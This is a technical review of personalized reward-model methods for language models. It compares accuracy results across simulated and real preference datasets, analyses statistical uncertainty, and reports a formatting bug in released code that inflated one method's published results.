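The pooled model scored 62.6% without any comparisons from the new rater. Personalizing was clearly more accurate than this with ten comparisons, but less accurate with five or fewer. A prior centred on the training raters' average weights should avoid this weakness, although Barreto and colleagues didn't test one.

The simulated raters never make mistakes, so perfect components with perfect weights would predict every choice. Yet going from 30 to 90 comparisons raised accuracy by only about two points, and a fifth of the predictions were still wrong. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the components, which have to capture things like the share of vowels in a text. Some may also come from the optimizer stopping before the weights had settled.

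Accuracy for unseen raters rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100, with each supplying about the same number of choices. Accuracy for the training raters tended to fall, because the same network had to fit more people. We would expect both results if the model learns less about individual raters and more about what they have in common as the group grows.

To vary how much raters disagreed, Barreto and colleagues changed the probability p that a rater likes any given property. At p = 0.5, every set of tastes is as common as its exact opposite, so each pair of answers splits the population evenly and no pooled model can do better than chance. As p approached 0.5, the pooled model got worse, but the models with at least 32 components did not. In another test, the unseen raters all came from a population with p = 0.65 and the training raters from populations with other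 values. This mismatch made both models less accurate, but it affected the pooled one much more because it can't adapt to the new raters.

The researchers also tried other ways of adapting to ten comparisons. Fitting new weights to the last layer of the pooled model gave 62.9%. As suggested earlier, the pooled network may have discarded the information that distinguishes raters. But this version also had 1,024 weights to estimate, too many for ten comparisons to determine. LoRe's success with numbers from a frozen reward model, described below, suggests that such networks can keep much of this information.

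Fitting a small nonlinear network together with the new raters' weights did worse still, at 55.4% with three hidden layers. Using 100 comparisons raised this only to 57.1%.

Reward models are meant to help choose answers, so Barreto and colleagues also tested theirs with best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They generated 40 answers per prompt and compared the pooled model's choices with those of the personalized model, which was adapted with 30 comparisons. The personalized model's choice more often had the higher true score for the rater, and its lead grew with n. This lead was not guaranteed to grow, because a larger n also gives a reward model more chances to pick an answer that it wrongly scores highly. The answers also came from different language models than the training data did.

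### Leaving one reward model out

Barreto and colleagues chose the 13 properties themselves, which gave them full control over the raters' tastes. They also ran a test without this control, using public reward models as raters, eight on one dataset and the ten from PersonalLLM on another. They trained on all but one of the reward models, then used 50 comparisons to adapt to the one left out, and repeated this for each model.

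Reward models tend to agree, so the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. This filter limits how accurate a pooled model can be. With eight reward models as raters, a model that always predicts the majority's choice is right at most 62.5% of the time on average, and with ten, at most 70%.

When the new rater was a reward model left out of training, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the pooled model in most cases. This test is harder than drawing new raters as random mixtures of the same ten reward models, because the left-out model has no copy among the training raters and may not be a mixture of them. There were also only seven or nine training raters, so they probably did not cover every taste. The results are therefore better evidence of adapting to unfamiliar tastes than a high score on PersonalLLM's usual raters,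 even though the advantage was less consistent.

### PReF against the two extremes

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a pooled model and with a separate reward model for each new rater. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If we pick at random one pair in which the rater preferred the first answer and one in which the rater preferred the second, the AUC is the probability that the first answer's predicted reward minus the second's is larger for the former pair. Guessing gives 50% for both AUC and accuracy, but the two measures aren't interchangeable.

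With fewer than ten comparisons, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than the pooled model's on both datasets. Answers selected with PReF also won more often against unpersonalized answers, by about 10% on the relabelled PRISM data and by over 25% on Attributes. A language model picked the winners, so the win rates depend on the same kind of simulation as the training data.

The separate models did poorly at these sizes, even though Shenfeld and colleagues froze most of the network to limit overfitting. Each model needed more than 500 comparisons from its rater to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF needed. This agrees with the theory on learning each rater's taste separately.

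With five comparisons, PReF beat its pooled model, but the reward-feature model did worse than its own pooled model. The number of possible raters explains at least part of the difference, because identifying one of PReF's 84 raters takes only about 6.4 bits of information, while identifying one of the reward-feature model's 8,192 takes 13. PReF also used a ridge penalty and fewer components, and it selected informative comparisons.

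On the relabelled PRISM data, PReF performed better with more training data and with larger networks, but network size mattered less as the data grew. A small network may therefore be enough for a developer with plenty of raters.

### Two tables that disagree

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM in 2025. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, the VRF paper, repeated the test in 2026 and got quite different results. Both tests used 1,000 training raters with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen raters with nine each. The table shows held-out accuracy for the unseen raters at α = 0.001.

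| Method | Original test, 2025 | Rerun, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training on the choices | 76.1% | 58.9% |
| Pooled reward model | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| PReF | not tested | 81.1% |
| VRF | not tested | 95.1% |

In each column, the researchers' own method is the most accurate and makes about half as many errors as the pooled model. But LoRe beats the pooled model by 6.9 points in the original test and trails it by 1.9 points in the rerun. The same reversal appears at the two other levels of diversity.

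Chance can't explain this, because the rerun's sampling error is about 0.3 points. The rerun used only nine test comparisons per unseen rater, where Bose and colleagues used 1,000, but it had 9,000 comparisons in total.

The set-ups differ in several documented ways. Bose and colleagues trained only weighted sums of a frozen reward model's outputs, whereas the rerun started from Qwen3-0.6B, a small general language model, and trained the whole network. Bose and colleagues chose LoRe's number of components by cross-validation and ran variational preference learning with its original settings. The VRF researchers searched a grid of up to 240 combinations of settings for VRF and tuned the other methods "following their original protocols". LoRe's original protocol can't have carried over unchanged, because its learning rate of 0.5 suits a single linear layer, while the rates tried for VRF were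 around 0.00004.

In the rerun, PReF scored 94.4% on new pairs for training raters, but only 81.1% for unseen raters. At α = 0.001, almost every unseen rater is a near-copy of about a hundred training raters, so components that work for one group should work for the other. The drop must therefore arise mainly when PReF estimates the weights from nine comparisons. Two possible causes, both conjectural, are a badly scaled ridge penalty and the default of zero, which ignores what the training raters have in common.

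LoRe's problem is different because it trailed the pooled model even before adaptation, scoring 89.4% for training raters against the pooled model's 90.3%. LoRe could have matched the pooled model by making all its components identical, so the gap suggests overfitting or poor optimization in training, most likely caused by unsuitable settings. Confirming this would require tuning LoRe properly on the same network.

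The reason the pooled model did better in the rerun is also unclear. Part of it may be that both teams built their PersonalLLM comparisons by pairing each rater's favourite of the eight answers with that rater's least favourite. Suppose one rater ranks three answers in the order A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. They disagree about A and B, but their comparisons are A over C and B over C, and a pooled model that gives C the lowest score predicts both. A pooled model must get a comparison wrong only when the choices form a circle, for example when one rater's favourite is another's least favourite and vice versa. The comparisons therefore leave out much of the raters' disagreement, and a network trained in full may benefit from this more than a weighted sum of frozen outputs does.

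A second possibility is that one rater's test prompts also occurred in other raters' training data. Bose and colleagues kept 1,000 prompts for testing and trained on the other 9,402. The VRF paper describes the dataset as having 9,402 prompts and mentions no separate test prompts. With 45,000 training comparisons, each prompt would come up almost five times on average. If the prompts did overlap, a fully trained network could have memorized which answers tend to win. That would help the pooled model, but it would help VRF as well.

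VRF's 95.1% is strong evidence that a network can recognize a rater's type from very few choices. Its encoder was trained on about a hundred raters of each type, and VRF assigns weights by the distance to a few learned bases, which suits a population of ten types. The result is weaker evidence about raters whose tastes lie between or outside those types. The low scores for LoRe and PReF show that these methods are sensitive to their setup, but not that they are worse when all the methods are tuned with equal care.

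### How simulation helps the methods

In PersonalLLM, each rater's reward is an exact weighted sum of ten reward functions, with non-negative weights that sum to one. LoRe and VRF assume this same form. Barreto and colleagues' raters also use exact weighted sums, but their weights can be positive or negative, as the reward-feature model assumes. Neither test includes raters who don't fit the assumed formula, such as someone who rejects any answer with a factual error, however good it is otherwise.

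These raters' weights also stay the same across prompts and never drift, although Zollo and colleagues suggest adding changes over time in future versions.

Both groups of raters also choose without noise. If a person with fixed tastes picked the wrong answer one time in five, even a perfect estimate of the weights would predict only 80% of that person's choices, and about two of their first nine comparisons would be misleading. Accuracies above 90% are possible on PersonalLLM only because its raters never make such mistakes. The raters played by GPT-4o are less consistent, but Shenfeld and colleagues removed one source of noise by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the two choices.

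Simulation also provides more training data than most people would supply. In the experiments of Barreto and colleagues, each training rater made 3,200 choices, which made the components better than they would have been with only a few choices per rater.

Simulated raters may in some respects be harder to predict than people. Their 13 likes and dislikes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others, whereas a person's tastes are often correlated. And because a reward model reflects the average of many people's choices, it has probably lost some of the differences between them. Barreto and colleagues therefore conjecture that their method's advantage in the leave-one-out test would have been larger if they had used those individual people instead of the reward models.

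## Do the gains hold for real people?

On simulated raters, the better personalized models make about half as many errors as a pooled model. On real people's choices, the best methods of 2026 usually improve held-out accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and several older methods do no better than the pooled model. One early test showed a ten-point gain, but later tests have not reproduced it.

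### Three collections of real choices

PRISM has many people with few comparisons each. Its 1,500 participants come from 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They scored several answers at a time, so researchers have to convert the scores into comparisons, and teams do this differently.

Suppose a participant scores four answers 90, 70, 65 and 20 out of 100. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, the VRF paper, keeps only the pair with the highest and lowest scores. PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues released in 2025 with their method SynthesizeMe, starts from all six pairs. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses this benchmark to test a reward model that writes out an evaluation before giving a score. It describes a filter that drops pairs with less than a 10% difference in quality, which in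 our example removes only the pair 70 and 65. Pairs with large gaps should be easier for any model to predict, so an accuracy of 65% in one study isn't necessarily better than 60% in another. It is only safe to compare methods within the same study.

The studies also include different participants. Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and divided the rest into 643 training raters and 643 unseen ones. They fitted each unseen rater's weights to half of that person's conversations, an average of 3.9 comparisons, and tested them on the other half. *One Adapts to Any* follows the same design. The VRF researchers used a demographically balanced subset of 1,246 people, with an average of 9.6 comparisons per unseen rater for fitting and 9.1 for testing. PersonalRewardBench includes 720 PRISM participants.

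For the Reddit TL;DR dataset, workers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. Only 40 workers made at least 50 choices, but these 40 average almost 4,000 each. Researchers usually train on 20 of them and treat the other 20 as unseen. To imitate scarce data, they use only 100 or 150 comparisons from each training worker and 50 from each unseen one. Bose and colleagues and *One Adapts to Any* draw these from one half of each worker's comparisons and test on the other half. Judging summaries probably leaves less room for personal taste than judging a conversation does.

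The third source is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), the website whose votes Fradkin and colleagues analysed. PersonalRewardBench includes 131 of its users. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses Chatbot Arena data, with 25 comparisons from each training rater and 12 from each unseen one.

### A ten-point gain that disappeared

Three teams have tested LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, on PRISM. The table gives held-out accuracy for unseen raters.

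| Method | Bose and colleagues | *One Adapts to Any* | VRF paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training on the choices | 57.3% | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| Pooled reward model | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | 64.9% | not tested |
| VRF | not tested | not tested | 61.6% |

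LoRe is ten points above the pooled model in the original test and slightly below it in both reruns. The VRF paper's rerun trains a small general language model in full, forms the pairs differently from the original and gives each rater more than twice as many comparisons. But *One Adapts to Any* keeps the original's participant filter, half-and-half split, 20 random repetitions and kind of frozen reward model. LoRe still scores 7.9 points lower there than in the original test, while the pooled model scores 3.2 points higher.

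The original result was surprising even without the reruns. The theory suggests that both the components and the weights should be hard to learn from four comparisons per person. Yet LoRe was 71.0% accurate for both training raters and unseen raters.

Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in the code that Bose and colleagues released. The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a programming-language list, so the rejected answer appeared in the formatted conversation with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could pick the chosen answer from the punctuation without learning anything about what people like. The test data had the same marks, so held-out accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers identically, accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as for the frozen reward model before any training.

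Eldagla and colleagues report that Bose and colleagues, in private correspondence, attributed the difference in reported accuracy to this fault. That is the best explanation available, but it doesn't fully account for the published numbers. The faulty code gives 98%, not the published 71.0%. The brackets also mark the rejected answer the same way for every rater, so they should help a pooled model just as much. The instructions for Bose and colleagues' code define the pooled model as LoRe with a single component. If both models had trained on the faulty data, we would expect both to be nearly perfect, but the published pooled model scored only 61.0%. Rerunning the original experiment with corrected data would show how much of LoRe's ten-point lead remains. Until then, the 71.0% isn't good evidence that LoRe helps real people.

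Overfitting is a likely reason that LoRe did slightly worse than the pooled model in the reruns, which the fault doesn't explain. Eldagla and colleagues tested the corrected code on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones, about three points worse than the frozen reward model. With one component it was only 0.4 points worse, and its accuracy fell as the researchers added components. The experiment measured accuracy on new choices by training raters, who had a median of 225 comparisons each, so it isn't a direct test of the PRISM results. But if LoRe can memorize choices from people with that much data, it can probably memorize PRISM's too.

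### How much of a one-point gain is luck?

Both newer methods in the table beat the pooled model from their own study, Meta Reward Modeling by 0.7 points and VRF by 1.4.

*One Adapts to Any* also reports a higher figure for Meta Reward Modeling, 65.2%, which would be one point above the pooled model. That version uses a newer frozen reward model, which is 0.6 points more accurate than the older one before any training. The paper describes most of the competing methods as using the older model, so the 0.7-point gain is the fairer estimate. The paper marks only the 65.2% result as statistically significant, based on a comparison with the best competing method.

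We can estimate how much such figures vary by chance. For N independent test comparisons and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

Bose and colleagues' design has 643 unseen raters with about 3.9 test comparisons each, or about 2,500 comparisons in total. At 62% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/2,500), or 1.0 percentage point. The VRF paper has about 5,700 test comparisons from unseen raters, which lowers the standard error to 0.6 points. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because a model that estimates a person's taste poorly tends to get several of that person's choices wrong.

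The difference between two models' accuracies can be more certain than either accuracy, because both models predict the same choices. Comparisons that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Suppose one model is a point more accurate than another on 2,500 comparisons, and they disagree on 10% of them. The standard error of the difference is then 0.6 points. It would be 1.4 points if each model had its own test set of the same size. A paired test analyses the differences directly, so it can detect a gain that the models' separate error bars would not show.

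*One Adapts to Any* averages its results over 20 random splits of the raters into training and unseen groups. This average depends much less on who lands in which group than the result of a single split would. But every split uses the same 1,287 people, so adding more splits would make the average more stable without providing any new information about people outside the dataset.

The gains of 0.7 and 1.4 points are therefore plausibly real, but they are small. The choice of network can matter more than personalization. *PEBS* (2026) trained a pooled model with seven billion parameters on PRISM and tested it on 5,402 comparisons from 278 unseen raters. The model scored 64.0%, about three points higher than a similar model with half a billion parameters.

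VRF gained less from a larger network. Its accuracy for unseen raters rose from 60.6% to 61.2% when the network grew from 0.6 billion to eight billion parameters, with both sizes trained by a less compute-intensive method. The test didn't include a pooled model, which might benefit more than VRF from the larger network and so reduce VRF's advantage. It would be worth repeating the comparison at the larger size.

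Describing a rater in words hasn't produced larger gains on PRISM either. SynthesizeMe infers a written persona from a person's earlier choices and gives it to a language model that judges new answers. In *One Adapts to Any*, it scored 63.4% with an ordinary language model as the judge and 64.5% when the researchers also fine-tuned the judge, compared with 64.2% for the pooled model. To save computation, the researchers tested SynthesizeMe on only a quarter of each person's test comparisons. They note that most personalized methods improve little on the pooled model, and that the SynthesizeMe researchers also found that personalization failed when each person gave little feedback.

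### More choices per person

On Reddit TL;DR, an unseen rater supplies 50 comparisons, so personalization should work better. Four studies, including one by Xu and colleagues, have tested it. The table shows accuracy for unseen raters when each training rater supplied 150 comparisons.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | *One Adapts to Any* | VRF paper | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.3% | 62.6% | 51.8% | 64.6% |
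| Pooled reward model | 64.3% | 68.2% | 60.4% | 65.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 67.9% | 56.7% | 57.0% |
| PAL | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| LoRe | 66.7% | 68.8% | 61.0% | 67.7% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | 69.5% | not tested | 69.6% |
| VRF | not tested | not tested | 62.4% | not tested |
| PerSPL | not tested | not tested | not tested | 70.3% |

Here LoRe beats the pooled model in every study, by 0.6 points in two and about 2.5 in the others. Unlike on PRISM, the direction of the result is the same across teams. VRF gains 2.0 points over its pooled model. Meta Reward Modeling gains 1.3 points in its own paper when all methods use the older frozen model.

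PerSPL, Xu and colleagues' method, has a much larger gain of 5.1 points, but part of it probably comes from a weak pooled model. Their frozen starting model scores 64.6%, and training it on everyone's choices adds only 0.6 points. In *One Adapts to Any*, the same kind of training adds 5.6 points to an older, less accurate starting model. Xu and colleagues' pooled model also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

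The difference seems to come from how the two studies trained the pooled model, not from the test data. Their scores are nearly the same for the newer frozen model that Xu and colleagues start from: *One Adapts to Any* reports 64.5%, and Xu and colleagues report 64.6%. For Meta Reward Modeling with that model, the two studies report 69.8% and 69.6%. PerSPL's gain is 0.7 points if we compare it with Meta Reward Modeling instead.

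PerSPL has the same architecture as LoRe but also learns from answers that nobody has compared. For each rater, it estimates the probability that the rater would choose an answer with a given score. It then labels the unjudged answers as good or bad for that rater, discards the uncertain labels, and trains on the rest and the real comparisons.

This only works if scores are comparable between prompts, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. The model predicts both choices correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores much higher than the chosen answer to the second. Xu and colleagues therefore penalize pairs whose average score is far from zero. Centring both pairs in the example gives each scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The method's 2.6-point lead over LoRe is some evidence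 that unjudged answers can partly make up for a shortage of comparisons. Using these answers requires no extra work from the rater.

The starting models in the first two columns should be about equally accurate, because both studies appear to use the same frozen reward model, which has not yet learned anything from the TL;DR choices. Yet it scores 57.3% in one study and 62.6% in the other. Eldagla and colleagues found a second fault in LoRe's released code that may explain the difference. The code used a column of numbers from inside the network instead of the final layer, which produces the reward. A starting model with this fault would make the improvement from training look larger than it was.

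Chen and colleagues reported the largest gain on TL;DR, with PAL 36% more accurate for unseen raters than the previous best method. None of the four studies in the table found a similar gain. PAL was within half a point of the pooled model in two of them and clearly worse in the other two. The comparison in the last column is unfair to PAL and variational preference learning, because Xu and colleagues ran both with the small, older language models from the methods' original code.

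The TL;DR results are also less certain than they look, because the many test comparisons come from few people. The VRF paper uses about 23,000 comparisons from 20 unseen raters. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be only 0.3 points. But suppose the benefit of personalization varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over 20 people then has a standard error of 0.7 points, no matter how many choices each of them made. We can be fairly sure that personalization helps predict these workers' choices, but less sure that it helps predict other people's.

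### A small test on Chatbot Arena

The results on Chatbot Arena are even less certain, because Xu and colleagues had only 571 test comparisons in each run. Even if all of them came from unseen raters, the standard error of an accuracy near 78% would be 1.7 percentage points.

With 12 comparisons from each unseen rater, the pooled model scored 78.1%, LoRe 78.4%, Meta Reward Modeling 77.2% and PerSPL 81.0%. The frozen reward model scored 76.9% without training on these people's choices. LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling are indistinguishable from the pooled model here. PerSPL's lead of 2.9 points over the pooled model is more promising, but less than twice the standard error of a single accuracy.

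Xu and colleagues also calculated intervals for the difference between PerSPL and the strongest competing method. They ran each experiment with five random seeds, took the difference for each seed, and resampled these five differences 20,000 times. For unseen raters, the interval excluded zero in four of five settings across their benchmarks, which include simulated raters. This is a paired analysis, but five differences are very few. If all five have the same sign, every resampled average does too, so the interval must exclude zero. Two equally good methods would produce five differences of the same sign one time in 16. More seeds would help, and resampling people instead of seeds would show whether the gain is likely to extend to other users.

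### Does knowing the person help at all?

A personalized model can beat a pooled one without learning anything about individuals, because it may have a better training procedure or starting weights that better describe the average person. To test whether the gain comes from personalization, we can compare the model with a version of itself that gives everyone the same weights.

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method for this comparison. They write each rater's weights as w̄ + δ, where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ is personal. A penalty keeps δ small unless the rater's choices support a larger value. Setting δ to zero after training gives a pooled model with exactly the same components.

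On Community Alignment, the full model predicted training raters' new choices about three points more accurately than the frozen reward model. But setting δ to zero changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the gain came from the shared weights. The result was the same without the penalty on δ and for the 37 raters who had at least 250 comparisons each, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the only reason δ didn't help.

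They then trained on 140 raters and adapted to 60 unseen ones, with these results:

| Comparisons from the new rater | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation didn't help at any number of comparisons. The loss at five comparisons suggests that the penalty was too weak for so little data, since a stronger one would have kept the weights closer to the shared ones. But a better penalty would only avoid the loss, since there was no gain even with 50 comparisons, as many as unseen raters supply in the TL;DR experiments.

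A method that finds no personal tastes might be unable to detect them. Eldagla and colleagues checked this by planting tastes in the PRISM data. They chose a direction in the frozen model's representation of the answers, removed the existing preference along it, and added an artificial one. To make raters disagree, they gave one group a preference for more of the quality represented by that direction and the other group a preference for less. With 15 comparisons per rater, the method's accuracy rose from 54% without a planted taste to 83% with a moderately strong one. Weights fitted to the individual predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single set fitted to everyone.

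So if PRISM's participants had belonged to two firm camps of this kind, the method would have detected them. Real disagreements may be weaker or depend on the prompt. Someone might want short answers to factual questions and long ones about personal problems, and a fixed preference for length can't represent that. The frozen reward model may also have lost some of the information that distinguishes raters, so a network trained to tell them apart might find differences that this method missed.

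The result also does not contradict the gains on TL;DR, which come from different people doing a different task. But the same check would make those gains, including Meta Reward Modeling's, easier to interpret.

A model's low accuracy may be partly due to people choosing inconsistently, rather than to personal taste it has yet to learn. Researchers could measure this inconsistency by showing the same people some pairs a second time. If participants repeated only 70% of their choices, for example, a model that predicts 65% of them correctly would already be close to the limit, whereas if they repeated 95%, it would have much more to learn.

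### Asking people about the answers

The purpose of predicting people's choices is to give them answers they like better. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether PReF does this in a study of 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to estimate their weights and personalize the answers. The volunteers preferred these answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

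This result is encouraging, especially because PReF had learned its components from a language model's choices. Those components evidently capture something that matters to people. But the interval is wide, about what we would expect from 92 independent judgments, and is compatible with either a modest or a strong preference. Narrowing it to three points either way would take roughly 950 judgments.

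The comparison with default answers also does not show why the volunteers preferred the personalized ones. A pooled reward model can improve on a language model's default answers too, by selecting qualities that nearly everybody likes. The 67% therefore measures the benefit of the whole system, including any general improvement in quality. FSPO's study with real people likewise tests a complete system.

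Most other work still relies on simulated judges at this stage. To test whether better predictions on PRISM lead to better answers, the VRF paper has each method choose among eight answers. GPT-5.1 sees the participant's profile and judges which answer suits that person. VRF did best, but no participant saw the answers.

A more informative human study would show each volunteer two answers to the same prompt, one selected with the volunteer's own weights and one with another volunteer's. Any general gain in quality would improve both answers equally, so a consistent preference for the first would have to come from using weights fitted to that volunteer.

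## Which raters are estimated badly, and can the method tell?

An average accuracy of 65% could hide some raters whom a method predicts badly. *One Adapts to Any* checks for this by ranking PRISM's unseen raters by how accurately the model predicts their test choices. With Meta Reward Modeling, accuracy averages 37.9% for the worst-predicted tenth of raters, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Competing methods score even lower on this measure, and the paper concludes that existing methods perform poorly for people with atypical tastes.

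### How much of this is luck?

A score below 50% suggests that the model has learned the opposite of what a rater likes. But when each rater has few test comparisons, some will score below 50% by chance.

Suppose the model has a 64.9% chance of correctly predicting each choice, whoever the rater is. With ten test comparisons per rater, it will by chance get four or fewer right for about one rater in ten. These raters make up nearly all of the worst tenth, whose average accuracy is 37.2%, even though all raters are equally predictable.

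The result depends on the number of test comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* reports an average of six dialogues per rater, half of them for testing, but doesn't say how many comparisons they yield. Bose and colleagues, whose design it follows, count about four. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, the VRF paper, has 9.1 test comparisons per unseen PRISM rater. The table shows the results that chance alone would produce.

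| | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, 4 test comparisons each | 21.2% | 32.2% | 45.9% |
| Luck, 9 each | 37.0% | 42.2% | 52.6% |
| Luck, 10 each | 37.2% | 43.6% | 52.6% |
| Luck, 20 each | 45.9% | 49.8% | 56.5% |
| Measured | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |

Raters can't have had only four test comparisons each, because real differences between them would push the worst tenth's average accuracy even further below 21%. With ten comparisons each, chance alone reproduces all three measured figures to within a point. If raters' true accuracies also varied with a standard deviation of ten points, the worst tenth would average only about 33%. Large differences between raters are therefore unlikely unless each had many more than ten test comparisons. With 20 each, about eight points of the drop would reflect real differences.

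A developer can split each rater's test comparisons in two, use one half to identify the worst tenth of raters, and score those raters on the other half. If their low scores on the first half were bad luck, they should average about 65% on the second.

The Reddit TL;DR data are better suited to the question because each worker has about 1,900 test comparisons on average. With that many, chance alone would put the worst two of 20 raters only about two points below the average. *One Adapts to Any* reports sharp drops for the worst raters on this dataset too. A drop of much more than two points would reflect a real difference between people, unless those two workers made few choices (the minimum was 50). But it could arise because some workers choose less consistently, even if the model has estimated their tastes well.

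### Giving hard raters more weight in training

Meta Reward Modeling tries to help badly predicted raters during training. After adapting to each training rater in a batch, it measures the loss Lᵢ on that rater's query set and multiplies it by

σ((Lᵢ − τ)/γ)

where τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharply the weight rises around it. In the main experiments, each batch has two raters, τ is the median of their losses, and γ is 0.5. If the losses are 0.9 and 0.5, the median is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. The harder rater's loss therefore counts 1.5 times as much.

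This raised the accuracy for the worst tenth of unseen raters from 37.2% to 37.9%. It also raised the overall average by 0.4 points, which alone would raise the worst tenth by about 0.5 points in the luck calculation. The remaining gain of about 0.2 points is specific to the worst raters, and it is smaller than the standard deviation across random splits, which is 0.8 to 0.9 points.

Concentrating on the hardest tenth of each batch instead of the hardest half lowered accuracy both overall and for the worst raters. This may be because a rater's high loss on a handful of comparisons often comes from luck or careless choices, so giving that rater more weight would mainly train the model on noise.

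### Why an estimate can be bad

The simplest cause of a bad estimate is too few comparisons. The rater has stable tastes that the components can represent, but many different weights fit the choices so far. More comparisons fix this if they test the directions that are still uncertain.

Estimating w takes more comparisons when the rater chooses inconsistently. If a rater's choices are close to coin tosses, halving the length of w without changing its direction roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to estimate the direction equally well. With enough comparisons the estimate becomes accurate, but predictions of the rater's choices remain poor, because even perfect weights can't predict a near coin toss.

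A rater's weights may also vary with the subject of the prompt. *P-GenRM* criticizes existing methods for reducing preferences that depend on the situation to a small, fixed set of principles. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), PRISM targets value-laden and controversial prompts, and participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They could therefore apply different standards to different subjects, such as a recipe and a political argument.

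Suppose a rater has weights (1, 0) for questions about work and (0, 1) for personal ones, and asks equally many of each. A single weight vector fitted to all the choices converges to equal weights, which are 45° from the rater's true weights on either subject. If difference vectors point equally often in all directions, the fitted vector misorders a quarter of all pairs, however many comparisons the rater makes. The developer could fit separate weights for each subject, but each set would have only half the data. Since components can depend on the prompt, one could also measure thoroughness on work questions alone. Training will produce such a component only if earlier raters differed in this respect.

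A similar problem arises when a rater's tastes change over time, because old choices pull the estimate toward tastes the rater no longer has. *One Adapts to Any* lists this among its limitations and notes that existing benchmarks mostly record preferences at a single point in time.

Finally, a rater may have a preference that no combination of the components can express, such as a wish for brevity when the components measure only thoroughness and friendliness. More comparisons from this rater don't help, so the developer needs new components.

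### What the posterior can reveal

The spread of the posterior over w shows how well the choices determine the weights. Near its peak, the posterior is roughly a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian including the penalty or prior. The predicted reward gap for a new pair then has mean ŵ·d and variance

s² = dᵀH⁻¹d

This is the quantity that PReF uses to choose its next question, without the factor ζ. To predict a choice, we should average the Bradley–Terry probability over the posterior instead of using only the best estimate. A standard approximation to that average is

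σ(ŵ·d / √(1 + πs²/8))

The rater in our example made the choices (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2), which gave weights of (0.59, 0.59) with a ridge penalty of 1. For that rater, consider two new pairs:

| Difference vector | Predicted gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Probability from ŵ alone | Probability averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.18 | 1.12 | 76% | 72% |
| (4, −2) | 1.18 | 2.67 | 76% | 65% |

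The best estimate treats the two pairs alike, but averaging shows that the second prediction is much less certain, because it depends on the exact balance between the two weights. Neither averaging nor the length of w affects which answer the model predicts, but averaging shows which predictions to trust.

However, the posterior assumes that the model is right, with one fixed weight vector and components that cover the rater's taste. Of the causes above, it directly measures only a shortage of comparisons. For the rater with different weights for work and personal questions, 1,000 comparisons whose component differences have a variance of one would bring the posterior standard deviation of each weight below 0.1, but the estimated weights would still put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

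A short estimated w is another warning sign, but carelessness, a missing component, and changing weights can all produce one. Showing some pairs twice would identify the careless raters. To check the others, the developer can fit the weights on one subject and test them on another.

### Does uncertainty improve calibration?

A model's predicted probabilities are calibrated if, for example, raters make about 70% of the choices to which it gives a 70% probability. VRF's variance-attenuated loss, described earlier, is meant to improve calibration by reducing the influence of training pairs on which a rater's components disagree. The loss uses the formula above, with the spread of the component gaps in place of the posterior variance.

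Removing this feature lowered VRF's accuracy for unseen raters by 1.6 to 3.5 points across three datasets. On PRISM, accuracy fell to 58.1%, below the pooled model's 60.2%.

The VRF paper also measures expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins by probability and averages the difference between predicted and actual frequencies. The results combine training raters and unseen ones:

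| Dataset | Pooled model | VRF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8.4 points | 2.7 points | −68% |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | 1.6 points | 1.0 point | −39% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training rater | 13.5 points | 7.6 points | −44% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training rater | 11.6 points | 12.2 points | +5% |

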